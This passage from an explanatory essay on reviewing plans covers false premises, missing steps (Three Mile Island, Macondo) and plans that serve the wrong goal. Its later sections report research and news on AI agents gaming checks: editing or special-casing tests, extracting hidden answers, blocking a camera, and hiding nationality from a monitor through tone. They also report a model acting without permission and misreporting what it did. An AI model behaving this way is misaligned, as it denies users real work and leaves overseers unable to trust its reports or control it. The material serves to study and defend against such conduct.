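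A translation can be valid PDDL and still have the wrong meaning, in which case the checker will give a definite answer to a different problem. In one web task used by Aghzal and colleagues, the goal was to find Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's PDDL step filtered for cars made "before 2015", which includes cars from the 1980s and excludes those from 2015. A checker that works from this step cannot detect the error, because it never receives the requested date range.

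In another task, the agent had to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list, and the model wrote "select the top result". That plan works only if the website lists activities by rating. It is a false-premise plan on any site that puts sponsored activities first.

Checks made while the agent is working avoid some of these problems because they can use the real state of the world. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature approach, and it reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. A monitor that blocked any deletion without a successful comparison would have let the office agent go ahead.

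Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead to a good result. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. If an agent still holds the false belief that led to a blocked action, it may well try to act on that belief in another way.

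These numbers are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields, and they rated only six of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. Newer models may also translate far better than those in the benchmark. But even a perfect translation would include any false beliefs the manager or the agent has about the archive.

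### Finding the false belief

A reviewer can start by listing what the plan takes for granted. For each step, the reviewer asks what has to be true for the step to work, how the author came to believe it, and what observation would show whether it is true. Some of an agent's beliefs come from a tool it used a minute ago, some come from the user, and some are guesses based on a name or on how such things usually work. The guesses deserve attention first.

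| What the plan for the drive takes for granted | How the agent came to believe it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The archive is a separate place | The name of the folder | Put a small test file in the archive and see whether it turns up among the old files |
| Nobody uses the old files | The "last opened" dates | Ask the people who have access to the folder |
| The archive has enough room | It never considered the question | Read the amount of free space |
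| The archive keeps files permanently | That is what archives are usually for | Ask whoever runs it about its deletion rules |

A list of beliefs is limited because people tend to write down the ones they already doubt. The operators at Three Mile Island would hardly have written "the pressurizer level shows how much water is in the reactor", because to them that was simply how to read the instrument. It helps to ask what each reading physically measures. Someone who asked this about the relief valve's light would have learned that it showed whether the controls had power, not whether the valve was open.

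Watching the work catches some of the false beliefs that nobody listed, if someone has written down what to expect. The Idaho procedures stated expected results, and the office agent's plan could have done the same for the copying step: "About 2,000 files copied. If not, stop and ask." The program would have reported zero, and the agent would have stopped two steps before the deletion.

A step's expected result has to describe what the user wants. Aghzal and colleagues had a language model look at the web page after each step and judge whether the step had achieved its purpose. If the purpose is "select the top result", the step passes this check even on a site that lists sponsored activities first. If the purpose is "select the activity with the highest rating", the check can fail and reveal that the agent's belief about the site was wrong.

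A dry run on one unimportant file tests the beliefs together. The agent could copy the file, compare the copy with the original, delete the original and look in the archive. The copy would be missing, and the office would have lost only that file. A preview mode, which lists what a program would do without doing it, is a weaker test. It would show the 2,000 files due for deletion, but not that their supposed copies would disappear with them.

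Some plans can't be tested safely on a small scale. Operators can't drain a working reactor to try out an emergency procedure, so they rehearse on simulators, which programmers build according to their beliefs about how the reactor behaves. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the simulator its operators trained on couldn't show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell.

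## Plans with something missing

In the plan for the shared drive, the agent wrongly believed that the archive was a separate place. It also never considered whether the archive had enough room. A plan with this second kind of flaw is incomplete, meaning it lacks a step, check, limit or fallback it needs.

The two faults are hard to separate, since a reviewer could describe any plan with a false premise as lacking a check of that premise. But a false premise is easier to find than an omission, because the text usually contains a step that works only if the premise is true, while it contains no sign of something the author never thought of.

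### What can be missing

Suppose a landlord leaves a tenant this note about letting trapped air out of a radiator: "Fit the key. Open the valve. Let the air out. Close the valve." Every instruction is correct, but the note has five kinds of gaps.

| What is missing | In the radiator note | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| A step | Turn the heating off first | The pump draws more air into the pipes |
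| A check of a precondition | Make sure that the radiator is cool | Hot water scalds the tenant's hand |
| A limit or stopping rule | Close the valve as soon as water comes out | Water runs onto the floor |
| A fallback | What to do if the valve won't close again | The room floods while the tenant looks for a plumber |
| A requirement that nobody wrote down | Keep the black water off the new carpet | The radiator works, and the tenant loses the deposit |

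A plumber would need none of the first four, so whether a plan is complete depends partly on who will carry it out. The consultancy ABS Group has a category for such gaps in its scheme of accident causes. *Missing Steps/Content/Situation Not Covered* gives the example of a chlorine release after an operator failed to check the strength of the caustic, an alkali, in a neutralizer. The procedure didn't mention the check, but most experienced operators made it anyway, so the omission did no harm until an operator did only what the procedure required.

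An AI agent may be more like the new operator than the experienced one. The coding agents tested by Liu and colleagues sometimes dropped a useful habit when it wasn't in their plan. The best models tested by Sun and colleagues seldom left out part of a task, but those tests counted omissions from a written task, so they provide little evidence about requirements that nobody wrote down.

### Counting the questions

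If a plan has 12 steps and a team applies all eight guide words to each, it asks 96 questions. If the plan needed a 13th step that its author forgot, the complete plan would have led to eight more questions, including what happens if someone skips that step, does it too early or does too much of it. The team can't tell from its worksheet that these questions are missing, because the 96 it contains are all sensible and answered.

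Only the optional guide word "missing" directs the team to absent content, and it accounts for 12 of the 96 questions. The team uses it to ask only what should come just before each written step, so in a 12-step plan it covers 12 of the 13 places where a step could be missing and leaves out the one after the last step. That gap matters because the end of a job is when people tidy up, reopen valves and tell the next shift what they did. Without the optional word, the team has 84 questions, all about steps already in the plan.

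"Missing" also gives the team less to work with than the other guide words do. "Skip", applied to "close the feed valve", describes an event that the team can picture. "Missing" only points to a place in the procedure, and the team has to remember what belongs there. Bridges and Clark give the examples of a forgotten welding permit and a forgotten instruction to open the discharge valve before starting a pump, both of which any refinery operator knows to include. The word helps people recall familiar steps, but it is unlikely to produce one that nobody in the room has met before. It is also less well suited to gaps that affect the whole plan, such as a missing spending limit or rule for when to give up, than to gaps at a particular point in the sequence.

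Reviews of deviations are much better at finding missing safeguards against mistakes than at finding missing actions that the plan needs even when nobody makes a mistake, such as turning the heating off. The team lists the existing safeguards for each deviation, and an empty cell is hard to overlook. For example, when the team applies "more" to "let the air out", it will notice that water runs onto the floor and that the plan has no instruction about when to stop.

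### Whether "step not performed" covers omissions

Bridges and Clark could object that their short form already covers this, since "step not performed" includes steps the procedure left out. That phrase led the refinery team to the bypass valve, which the procedure never mentioned.

The team could find the missing action because closing the bypass is part of blocking in the feed. If the bypass is open, olefin still flows and the step hasn't achieved its purpose. ABS Group describes a similar gap in the instruction "replace the pump", which covered numerous actions, including an electrical lockout that the mechanic got wrong. In both cases, a team that asks what the written step is meant to achieve will find the missing action.

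But suppose the written step is "fill the vessel with fuel gas". Air and fuel gas can explode, so someone must first flush out the air, and the author forgot this step. Someone can fill the vessel completely without flushing it, so the written step's intent doesn't include flushing. Under "step not performed", no gas enters the vessel, which is harmless. The team will think of the air only if a member already knows about the hazard. The objection therefore holds when the missing action is part of a written step, but not when it is a separate step that the author forgot.

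### The last days at Macondo

In April 2010, the crew of the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well called Macondo for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Before the rig could leave, the crew had to carry out a "temporary abandonment", which meant sealing the well so that another rig could later prepare it for production. On 20 April, partway through this job, gas came up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) puts the oil spill at nearly 5 million barrels.

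Until then, a column of heavy drilling mud had held back the oil and gas. The mud filled the well and the riser, the pipe from the seabed up to the rig. The rig would take the riser with it, so something else had to hold back the oil and gas. Just after midnight that morning, contractors had finished pumping cement to the bottom of the well. A second cement plug, higher up, was to be the backup. In an emergency, the crew could also close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed.

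At 10:43 a.m., a BP engineer, Brian Morel, emailed the procedure for the day. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* gives its seven steps:

1. Perform a positive-pressure test (pump up the pressure inside the well and see whether it holds).
2. Lower the drill pipe to 8,367 feet, which is 3,300 feet below the seabed.
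3. Replace the mud above that depth in the well with seawater, which is much lighter.
4. Perform a negative-pressure test (release the pressure and see whether anything leaks in).
5. Pump seawater into the riser to push out the mud there.
6. Put in the second cement plug, known as the surface plug, at the depth reached in step 2.
7. Set the lockdown sleeve, a device that locks the well's steel lining to the wellhead.

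The crew never got past step 5. They had first seen the procedure, the latest of several versions, at 11 a.m. that day. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, a longer account from the same commission, counts at least four changes in nine days.

| Date | Main features of the plan |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Lockdown sleeve first, then a shallow plug in seawater; no negative-pressure test |
| 14 April | A deep plug, set while the riser is still full of mud; a negative-pressure test, but only after the plug is in place; sleeve last |
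| 15 April | Negative-pressure test, then seawater in the riser, then the deep plug, then the sleeve |
| 16 April | As on 15 April, with the test on the "kill line", a side pipe that runs down to the blowout preventer |
| 20 April | One test, halfway through replacing the mud |

The plan of 14 April would have put a second barrier in the well before the mud left the riser. The next day's plan dropped this protection, apparently without anyone considering the consequences. Morel emailed his colleagues to ask whether anyone objected to putting in the seawater first and the plug afterwards, and one replied, "Seems ok to me." A team leader, Gregg Walz, later said that there was "no structured approval process". The National Commission found no evidence that the changes went through any formal risk assessment. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, several of the decisions may have made sense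 in isolation, and the danger came largely from their combination. The final version of the plan is also hard to identify. *Negative Test Protocols*, a collection of documents from BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, includes a second note that Morel sent at 3:36 p.m., about half an hour after the crew had begun preparing for the test.

The negative-pressure test was the only one that checked the cement at the bottom. The crew releases the pressure, closes the pipe and watches. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. That evening the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and each time it came back, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to witnesses, one of the rig's supervisors blamed a "bladder effect", in which mud in the riser pressed on a rubber seal, which pressed on the fluid below. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line. The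 pressure there stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe still showed 1,400, although both pipes led to the same well and should have shown the same pressure. At 8 p.m. the crew declared the test a success and went on to step 5.

Step 4 had no limit and no fallback. The National Commission found no standard procedure for running or interpreting the test in the regulations, in industry protocols, or at BP or Transocean, which owned the rig. BP's engineers gave the crew no specific procedure either. The *Chief Counsel's Report* adds that nobody had calculated how much fluid to expect. The second release produced 15 barrels, when a calculation would have predicted three to five. There was also no enforced rule about calling shore when the data were confusing. In a statement reported by Claims Journal (2011), the commission said that the blowout might never have happened if the crew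 had consulted an experienced BP engineer who was visiting the rig, or one on shore.

People probably knew some of what the plan left out. In testimony that BSEE reproduces, Transocean's senior manager on the rig said that the drill pipe and the kill line should show the same pressure. If the plan had included one line with this expectation and an instruction to stop if the pressures differed, it would have ruled out the crew's conclusion.

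### What a review of the final text could have found

A team doing a procedural HAZOP on the seven steps at 11 a.m. would have had a good chance of finding the gap in step 4. Under "skip" and "other than", it would have asked what happens if the crew omits or misreads the test, and the answer is a blowout. Somebody would probably then have asked how the crew could recognise a failed test and found nothing about it in the plan. A team that followed the rule against reviewing checks might have missed this, because it would have listed the test as a safeguard for step 5 without examining it.

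Step 5 is harder, because it was dangerous even when the crew did it correctly. Most of the guide words lead away from the problem, but "missing" would have prompted the team to ask whether the plan lacked a precaution before the crew removed the mud. BP had put extra plugs partway down other wells, yet the *Chief Counsel's Report* found that the Macondo engineers apparently never considered one here. An outsider might well have suggested one.

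Applying "out of sequence" to step 6 would have produced a deviation in which the crew sets the plug too early, before seawater replaces the mud in the riser. This is the safer order, but the worksheet would have recorded it as an error that might let mud contaminate the cement. An alert team member could have noticed that the deviation reduced the hazard.

Other gaps were unrelated to the seven steps, and nothing in the text would have made a reviewer ask about them. At 7:30 that morning, BP had decided to send home a team of technicians who were waiting to examine the cement with instruments. Halliburton, the cement contractor, had repeatedly gotten laboratory results suggesting that the cement mixture was unstable, and apparently didn't report some of them to BP.

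All of this is easier to see afterwards, and finding the gaps might not have prevented the blowout. The National Commission thought it may never be possible to know how much each misstep contributed. The crew also missed later signs that gas was entering the well, when closing the blowout preventer could still have helped.

### Searching for what is absent

To find what a plan leaves out, a reviewer has to start from something other than its written steps, such as the harm to be prevented. The reviewer lists the states the plan must never reach and asks which step or barrier prevents each one. The Macondo plan, where the harm was oil and gas reaching the rig, shows why the reviewer needs to ask this for each stage of the job.

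| Stage | Heavy mud | Cement at the bottom | Surface plug | Blowout preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 | Holds back the oil and gas | In place, untested | Absent | Crew can close it |
| During step 5 | Too little left | In place, with step 4 as its only test | Absent | Open, and useful only if somebody notices the flow in time |
| After step 6 | Too little left | In place | In place | Rig will take it away |

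The middle row has one physical barrier. Oil and gas began to flow during this replacement of mud with seawater, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

A reviewer can also compare the plan with standing requirements, which apply even if the plan's author forgot them. BP's manuals required two independent, tested barriers in every path from the reservoir to the surface. The *Chief Counsel's Report* notes that they didn't specify where the barriers should go or how to set them. The finished well would have had two cement barriers, so an engineer who checked only the final state could have concluded that the plan met the requirement.

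Requirements also have exceptions. The plug was deeper than the regulations allowed without special permission, so BP requested permission. According to BSEE's *APD Departures at the Macondo Well*, BP said the depth would reduce the chance of damaging the sleeve's sealing area. The regulator approved the request the same day. A later US rule, described by BSEE (2012), requires two barriers before an operator removes the blowout preventer. The preventer was still in place when the Macondo well blew out, so this clause alone wouldn't have prohibited step 5.

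Working backwards from the goal is the reverse of the plan checker's method. Let *G* be the set of facts that must be true at the end. The reviewer takes the steps from last to first. For each action *a*, the reviewer removes from *G* the facts that the action makes true and adds its preconditions:

*G′* = (*G* \ *add*(*a*)) ∪ *pre*(*a*)

If the action would make something in *G* false, it undoes part of the plan's work. Anything left in *G* after the first step must be true before the work starts. If it isn't, the plan is missing a step.

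Finally, the reviewer can require each step to have an exit, meaning a plan for what to do if the step fails, stops halfway or gives an unexpected result. The choices are usually to retry, undo the step, use another method, or stop and ask someone. At Macondo, the negative-pressure test was the step that most needed an exit.

Take a small example. The manager of a wholesale business asks an agent to chase late payments, and the agent proposes the following plan:

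1. Export the list of unpaid invoices from the accounts program.
2. Select those more than 30 days overdue.
3. Write a reminder for each invoice.
4. Email the reminders.
5. Report how many went out.

The short form of HAZOP gives ten questions about this plan, such as what happens if the agent skips step 2 (customers whose bills aren't late get reminders). The backward search starts from the goal, "every customer who is 30 days late has had a reminder". Step 4 sends the reminders, but needs written reminders and current addresses. Step 3 writes the reminders, but needs the right selection of invoices. Step 2 selects the invoices, but needs a correct list. Step 1 supplies the list, which is correct only if the accounts include every payment. No step ensures that the addresses are current or that the accounts include every payment. The bookkeeper enters payments on Fridays and the agent is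 about to run the plan on a Thursday, so the accounts may be missing payments received since the previous Friday.

| Starting point | Question | Gap in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A harm | Which step prevents the agent from flooding one customer with emails? | None. A customer with nine late invoices will get nine reminders |
| The goal | Which step makes sure that the accounts include every payment? | None. The agent should compare the list with this week's bank statement |
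| An exit for each step | What if the mail server stops after 100 of 150 emails? | The agent keeps no record of who has had one, so a retry sends 100 of them twice |
| Standing requirements | Which company rules cover letters to customers? | Only the lawyer may write to customers who dispute a bill |

The agent can't unsend emails, so step 4 also needs a condition for stopping before any go out, perhaps a rule that the agent asks the manager if there are more than 200 to send.

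### Why no list can prove completeness

A team that does all this can still miss something. It may be able to show that a step prevents every harm on its list, but this doesn't show that the list is complete. To show that, the team would need another list of everything that could go wrong, and would then have to show that the second list is complete.

The backward search has the same difficulty, because the list of an action's preconditions has no natural end. Sending an email requires an address, a working server, a customer who still reads that mailbox, a spam filter that lets the message through, and so on. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. In a formal model the search ends, because someone has written down a finite set of facts and actions. A program can then show that the plan meets every precondition in the model, but not that the model includes every fact that matters.

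A team can still estimate how much it has missed. Software inspectors have borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two reviewers search the same plan separately. If the first finds *n*₁ gaps, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* gaps are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one reviewer finds six gaps and the other finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. If they had found none in common, the formula would give no estimate, which is a sign that the search is still at an early stage.

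The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. Gaps that neither reviewer would ever think of don't affect the estimate, so the true total is usually higher. Two copies of the same language model would tend to find and miss the same gaps, which would make a plan look more complete than it is.

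## Plans that serve the wrong goal

Even if a reviewer finds every gap in a plan and every false belief behind it, the plan can still be wrong because it pursues the wrong goal. A wrong-goal plan is sound and complete, but for a different goal from the one the requester had in mind.

Suppose a furniture shop has 400 open complaints. The manager tells an AI agent, "Get the number of open complaints below 50 by Friday," and the agent proposes this plan:

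1. List all open complaints.
2. Select those whose customers haven't written for 14 days.
3. Mark the selected complaints as closed.
4. Report how many remain open.

The manager wants customers to get an answer, but she asked only for a lower number, and the plan lowers it without answering anybody. A reviewer therefore has three goals to compare: the one she intends, the one she stated and the one the plan serves. Here the plan serves the stated goal but not the intended one. The manager is partly to blame because she could have asked for answers, though a human assistant would probably have known what she meant.

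### How the three goals come apart

| | Goal intended | Goal stated | Goal the plan serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread request** | The council debates a motion on Monday | "Table the motion on Monday" | The council postpones the motion |
| **Proxy** | Customers get an answer | "Get open complaints below 50" | Fewer than 50 complaints are open |
| **Unstated purpose** | A quiet room near the conference | "Book a quiet room near the conference" | The firm that runs the agent earns a commission |

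In the first row, a British councillor uses "table" to mean "put forward", and the agent takes it in the American sense of "postpone". Misreadings like this are rare, and even the weakest model tested by Sun and colleagues made them in only 7.8% of its whole plans. They are also fairly easy to catch, because an agent that has to restate the goal in other words will write "postpone the motion".

A proxy is a measure that usually goes along with the aim, such as the number of open complaints. Proxies matter especially for AI models because developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model gives each result a score called the reward, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designer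 would reject if they understood it. In programming, the reward often comes from tests, which run the code on known inputs and check the answers. A model can earn the reward by fixing the code, or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

An unstated purpose can come from someone other than the AI. In the hotel example, the firm that runs the agent may have instructed it to favour hotels that pay a commission. The traveller sees the plan "compare hotels near the venue and book the best one", which doesn't mention that commissions affect which hotel counts as best.

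### Why the guide words don't help

In the shop's plan, step 3 is meant to close the selected complaints. Under "skip", the complaints stay open and the agent misses the Friday target. Under "other than", the agent closes a complaint from a customer who wrote yesterday. The team might recommend a second check of the dates and a rule that stops automatic emails from reopening a closed complaint. Both recommendations would help the agent close complaints that nobody has answered.

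When a plan serves the wrong goal, the agent does every step as written, each step achieves its intent, and the plan meets its goal, so the team has no deviation to record. A plan based on a false premise, by contrast, eventually fails to meet its own goal, as when the office's old files disappear.

If the agent skips step 3, the customers are better off, because their complaints stay on a list where somebody may answer them. When a deviation helps the people the work is for, the intent of the step may be wrong. In the Macondo plan, too, setting the cement plug "too early" was the safer order. But a team that works from the stated goal will record on the worksheet how skipping step 3 affects the target, not how it helps the customers.

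### Two plans with identical steps

Suppose a company's payroll program underpays overtime and fails a test that checks whether it pays five hours of overtime for a 45-hour week. Two agents receive the same request and propose the same plan, word for word: read the failing test, find the code that calculates overtime, change the code until the test passes, run the other tests, and report. One agent, the pay agent, acts to get the staff paid correctly, while the other, the test agent, acts to make tests pass.

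A HAZOP of the two plans would produce identical worksheets, because the team works from the steps. Watching the agents wouldn't reveal a difference either if the test is right and they repair the code in the ordinary way, because both do the same work and the staff get the right pay.

Suppose the test contains a typo and requires six hours of overtime for a 45-hour week. The pay agent stops and tells the manager that the test is wrong. The test agent changes the code so that everyone who works 45 hours gets an extra hour's pay, or adds a line that gives the extra hour only for the week in the test.

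To put this more formally, let π(*s*) be what an agent does in situation *s*, and let *E* be the set of situations that the plan covers. For these two agents,

π<sub>pay</sub>(*s*) = π<sub>test</sub>(*s*) for every *s* in *E*.

The agents differ only in situations outside *E*, where the plan has no instructions and each agent's actions depend on its goal. A more detailed plan makes *E* larger. If the manager adds "if the test contradicts the overtime rules, stop and ask", the test agent has to break the plan to reach its goal, and someone who compares its actions with the plan can see that.

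Farquhar and colleagues built an experiment quite close to this one. A language model first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. They invented the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. They trained one version of the loan model by ordinary reinforcement learning and another by their method, MONA.

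Both versions carried out the same two steps and almost never incurred the penalty, but the ordinary version scored higher than is possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary version's score dropped sharply, while the MONA version's hardly moved. The ordinary version had been conveying nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English applicant with the same figures as having very little disposable income.

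A reviewer reading one of these summaries would have seen nothing wrong. It is less clear whether the model was hiding from the monitor. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention it before this training.

### Whether goals matter if every step is acceptable

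A reviewer could say that an agent's goal is irrelevant if every step has acceptable effects, just as a customer doesn't care why her locksmith does the work as long as the door locks.

Some plans can be judged by their commands and the effects of those commands alone. If ordinary software carries out a fixed list of commands, stops at anything unexpected and can't revise the list, then the goal behind the list has no further influence once the user has approved the list.

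Most agents fill in details as they go and may replan after a failure. Approving the steps of the first plan gives little assurance about a new one, which the agent will write to serve whatever goal it has.

A plan can also be harmful when each of its steps is acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for cases where the undesired result requires at least two steps. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent moves around a grid with two blocks and gets a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. The agent can instead block the camera's view with one block and then get both blocks into the hole. A reviewer who checked each move separately would see only the agent doing its assigned task of moving blocks.

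The objection also assumes that the reviewer can see every effect that matters. In the loan experiment, the summary did harm through its tone, and the researchers found this by comparing decisions on altered applications. The objection works for a reviewer who knows all of a plan's effects, including how they combine, in every situation the agent may meet, but a reviewer who knows less needs some idea of the goal.

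### What coding agents do when a test is wrong

The faulty payroll test resembles those in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. In "one-off" tasks it changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and in "conflicting" tasks it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task whose altered tests passed.

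The agents could read and edit the tests, but they had instructions not to edit them and to stop if a test contradicted the description. An agent that followed these instructions would never pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model broke the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally passed more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

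On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. The loosest version told the model to "pass all tests", so a model that passed could have been obeying a contradictory request. But GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still passed more than 85% of the tasks when the instructions no longer mentioned passing tests.

For someone reviewing plans, the most useful result is that some agents cheated much less when they had a way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let the agents submit a message that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. GPT-5 usually took the option to stop, which an agent determined to pass by any means would have ignored, so the goal an agent serves seems to depend partly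 on which options its instructions allow.

These models date from 2025, but later work has found similar behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting short cuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate at which models took the short cuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never took them on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

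Difficulty also mattered in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which used 20 hard repairs from three large open-source projects. Gui removed later versions of the code from the agents' environment and blocked their internet access, so they had no finished solution to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Typically the model made an honest attempt first and began searching once it got stuck. Programmers also look through a project's history in their normal work, so the results depend on how Gui distinguished cheating from routine searches, which weren't counted.

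If agents typically switch goals when they get stuck, the plan a manager approves at the start may be honest. Approving it can't rule out a later switch, but the plan can include an instruction to stop and report when the honest approach fails.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between agents' results on visible tests, which check each feature of a program separately, and hidden tests, which check the features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. The paper treats this gap as reward hacking, but it could also come from ordinary bugs, since features that work separately often fail together. Smaller models had larger gaps, which would also fit a lack of skill.

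### When the measurement depends on the goal

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem of proxies when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

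| How METR treats the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in the same runs. GPT-5.6 Sol can apparently do tasks that take a person weeks if the goal is a passing score, but only tasks that take about a day and a half of work if the goal is to solve the problem within the rules. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, partly because excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks.

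In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

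Jain also said that the new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning stopping before the job is done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI has difficulty balancing persistence against staying within bounds. The limits a user sets are part of what she intends, so an agent's plan that breaks them serves a different goal, even if it aims at exactly the result she asked for.

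The news reports don't say how often the model overstepped. It seems to have been worse in this respect than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI released the next version in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Training on a judgement of each step

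MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It aims to stop a model from learning multi-step reward hacks even when nobody would recognise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model to choose actions that maximise the total of present and future rewards:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA ignores the later rewards and uses only

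*r*₁ + *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the current step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model. The overseer looks ahead, but the training doesn't use what actually happens later.

In the camera experiment, each block in the hole earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01. If the honest route takes 4 moves and the camera trick takes 12, then, ignoring the discount, the honest route earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 points and the trick earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the trick. Under MONA, putting a block in front of the camera loses 0.01 points and gets no credit for the second point later. The model will learn this move only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who wants one block in the hole has no reason to approve.

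In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment differs from ordinary training of a capable model.

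The main cost of MONA is that it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA also leaves several problems unsolved:

- It doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as copying the expected answers straight into the code.
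- The model still has an incentive to make a step look good to the overseer.
- The protection disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, nationality influenced the decisions again.
- A model may acquire a wrong goal in some other way than through rewards for later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they consider monitoring a better first response. Their experiments used a small model on two-step tasks and a toy grid. A manager reviewing a plan can't retrain the agent, but she can follow the same rule and approve only steps whose usefulness is clear. This can prevent a harmful sequence even if she doesn't recognise it as harmful.

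### Three tests for a reviewer

**Does the stated goal need every step?** The backward search for missing steps also reveals unnecessary ones, which neither the goal nor any later step depends on. Suppose the hotel agent's plan includes "send the traveller's phone number to partner companies". The booking doesn't depend on this, so the traveller should ask why it is there.

The shop's plan passes this test because the agent needs every step to get the number below 50. The reviewer has to use the intended goal for the test to work, since closing a complaint isn't necessary to answer it. The test also raises false alarms about backups and checks, which are often unnecessary for the goal when all goes well. Asking the agent to justify a step isn't enough. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that 72% of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often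 one that presented the shortcut as legitimate. Reviewing the complete record of a run may not be enough either. Language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs.

To check whether a plan asks for more access than it needs, the reviewer lists what the agent must read, change or send at each step and compares the list with the permissions the agent requests. An agent that books hotels needs the traveller's dates and a way to pay, but not her whole mailbox.

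Cutting unnecessary access can help a lot. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment reduced the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the success rate. But many plans that serve the wrong goal need no extra access. The shop's agent, for example, must be able to close complaints to do its job. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them but could still write code that recognised them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

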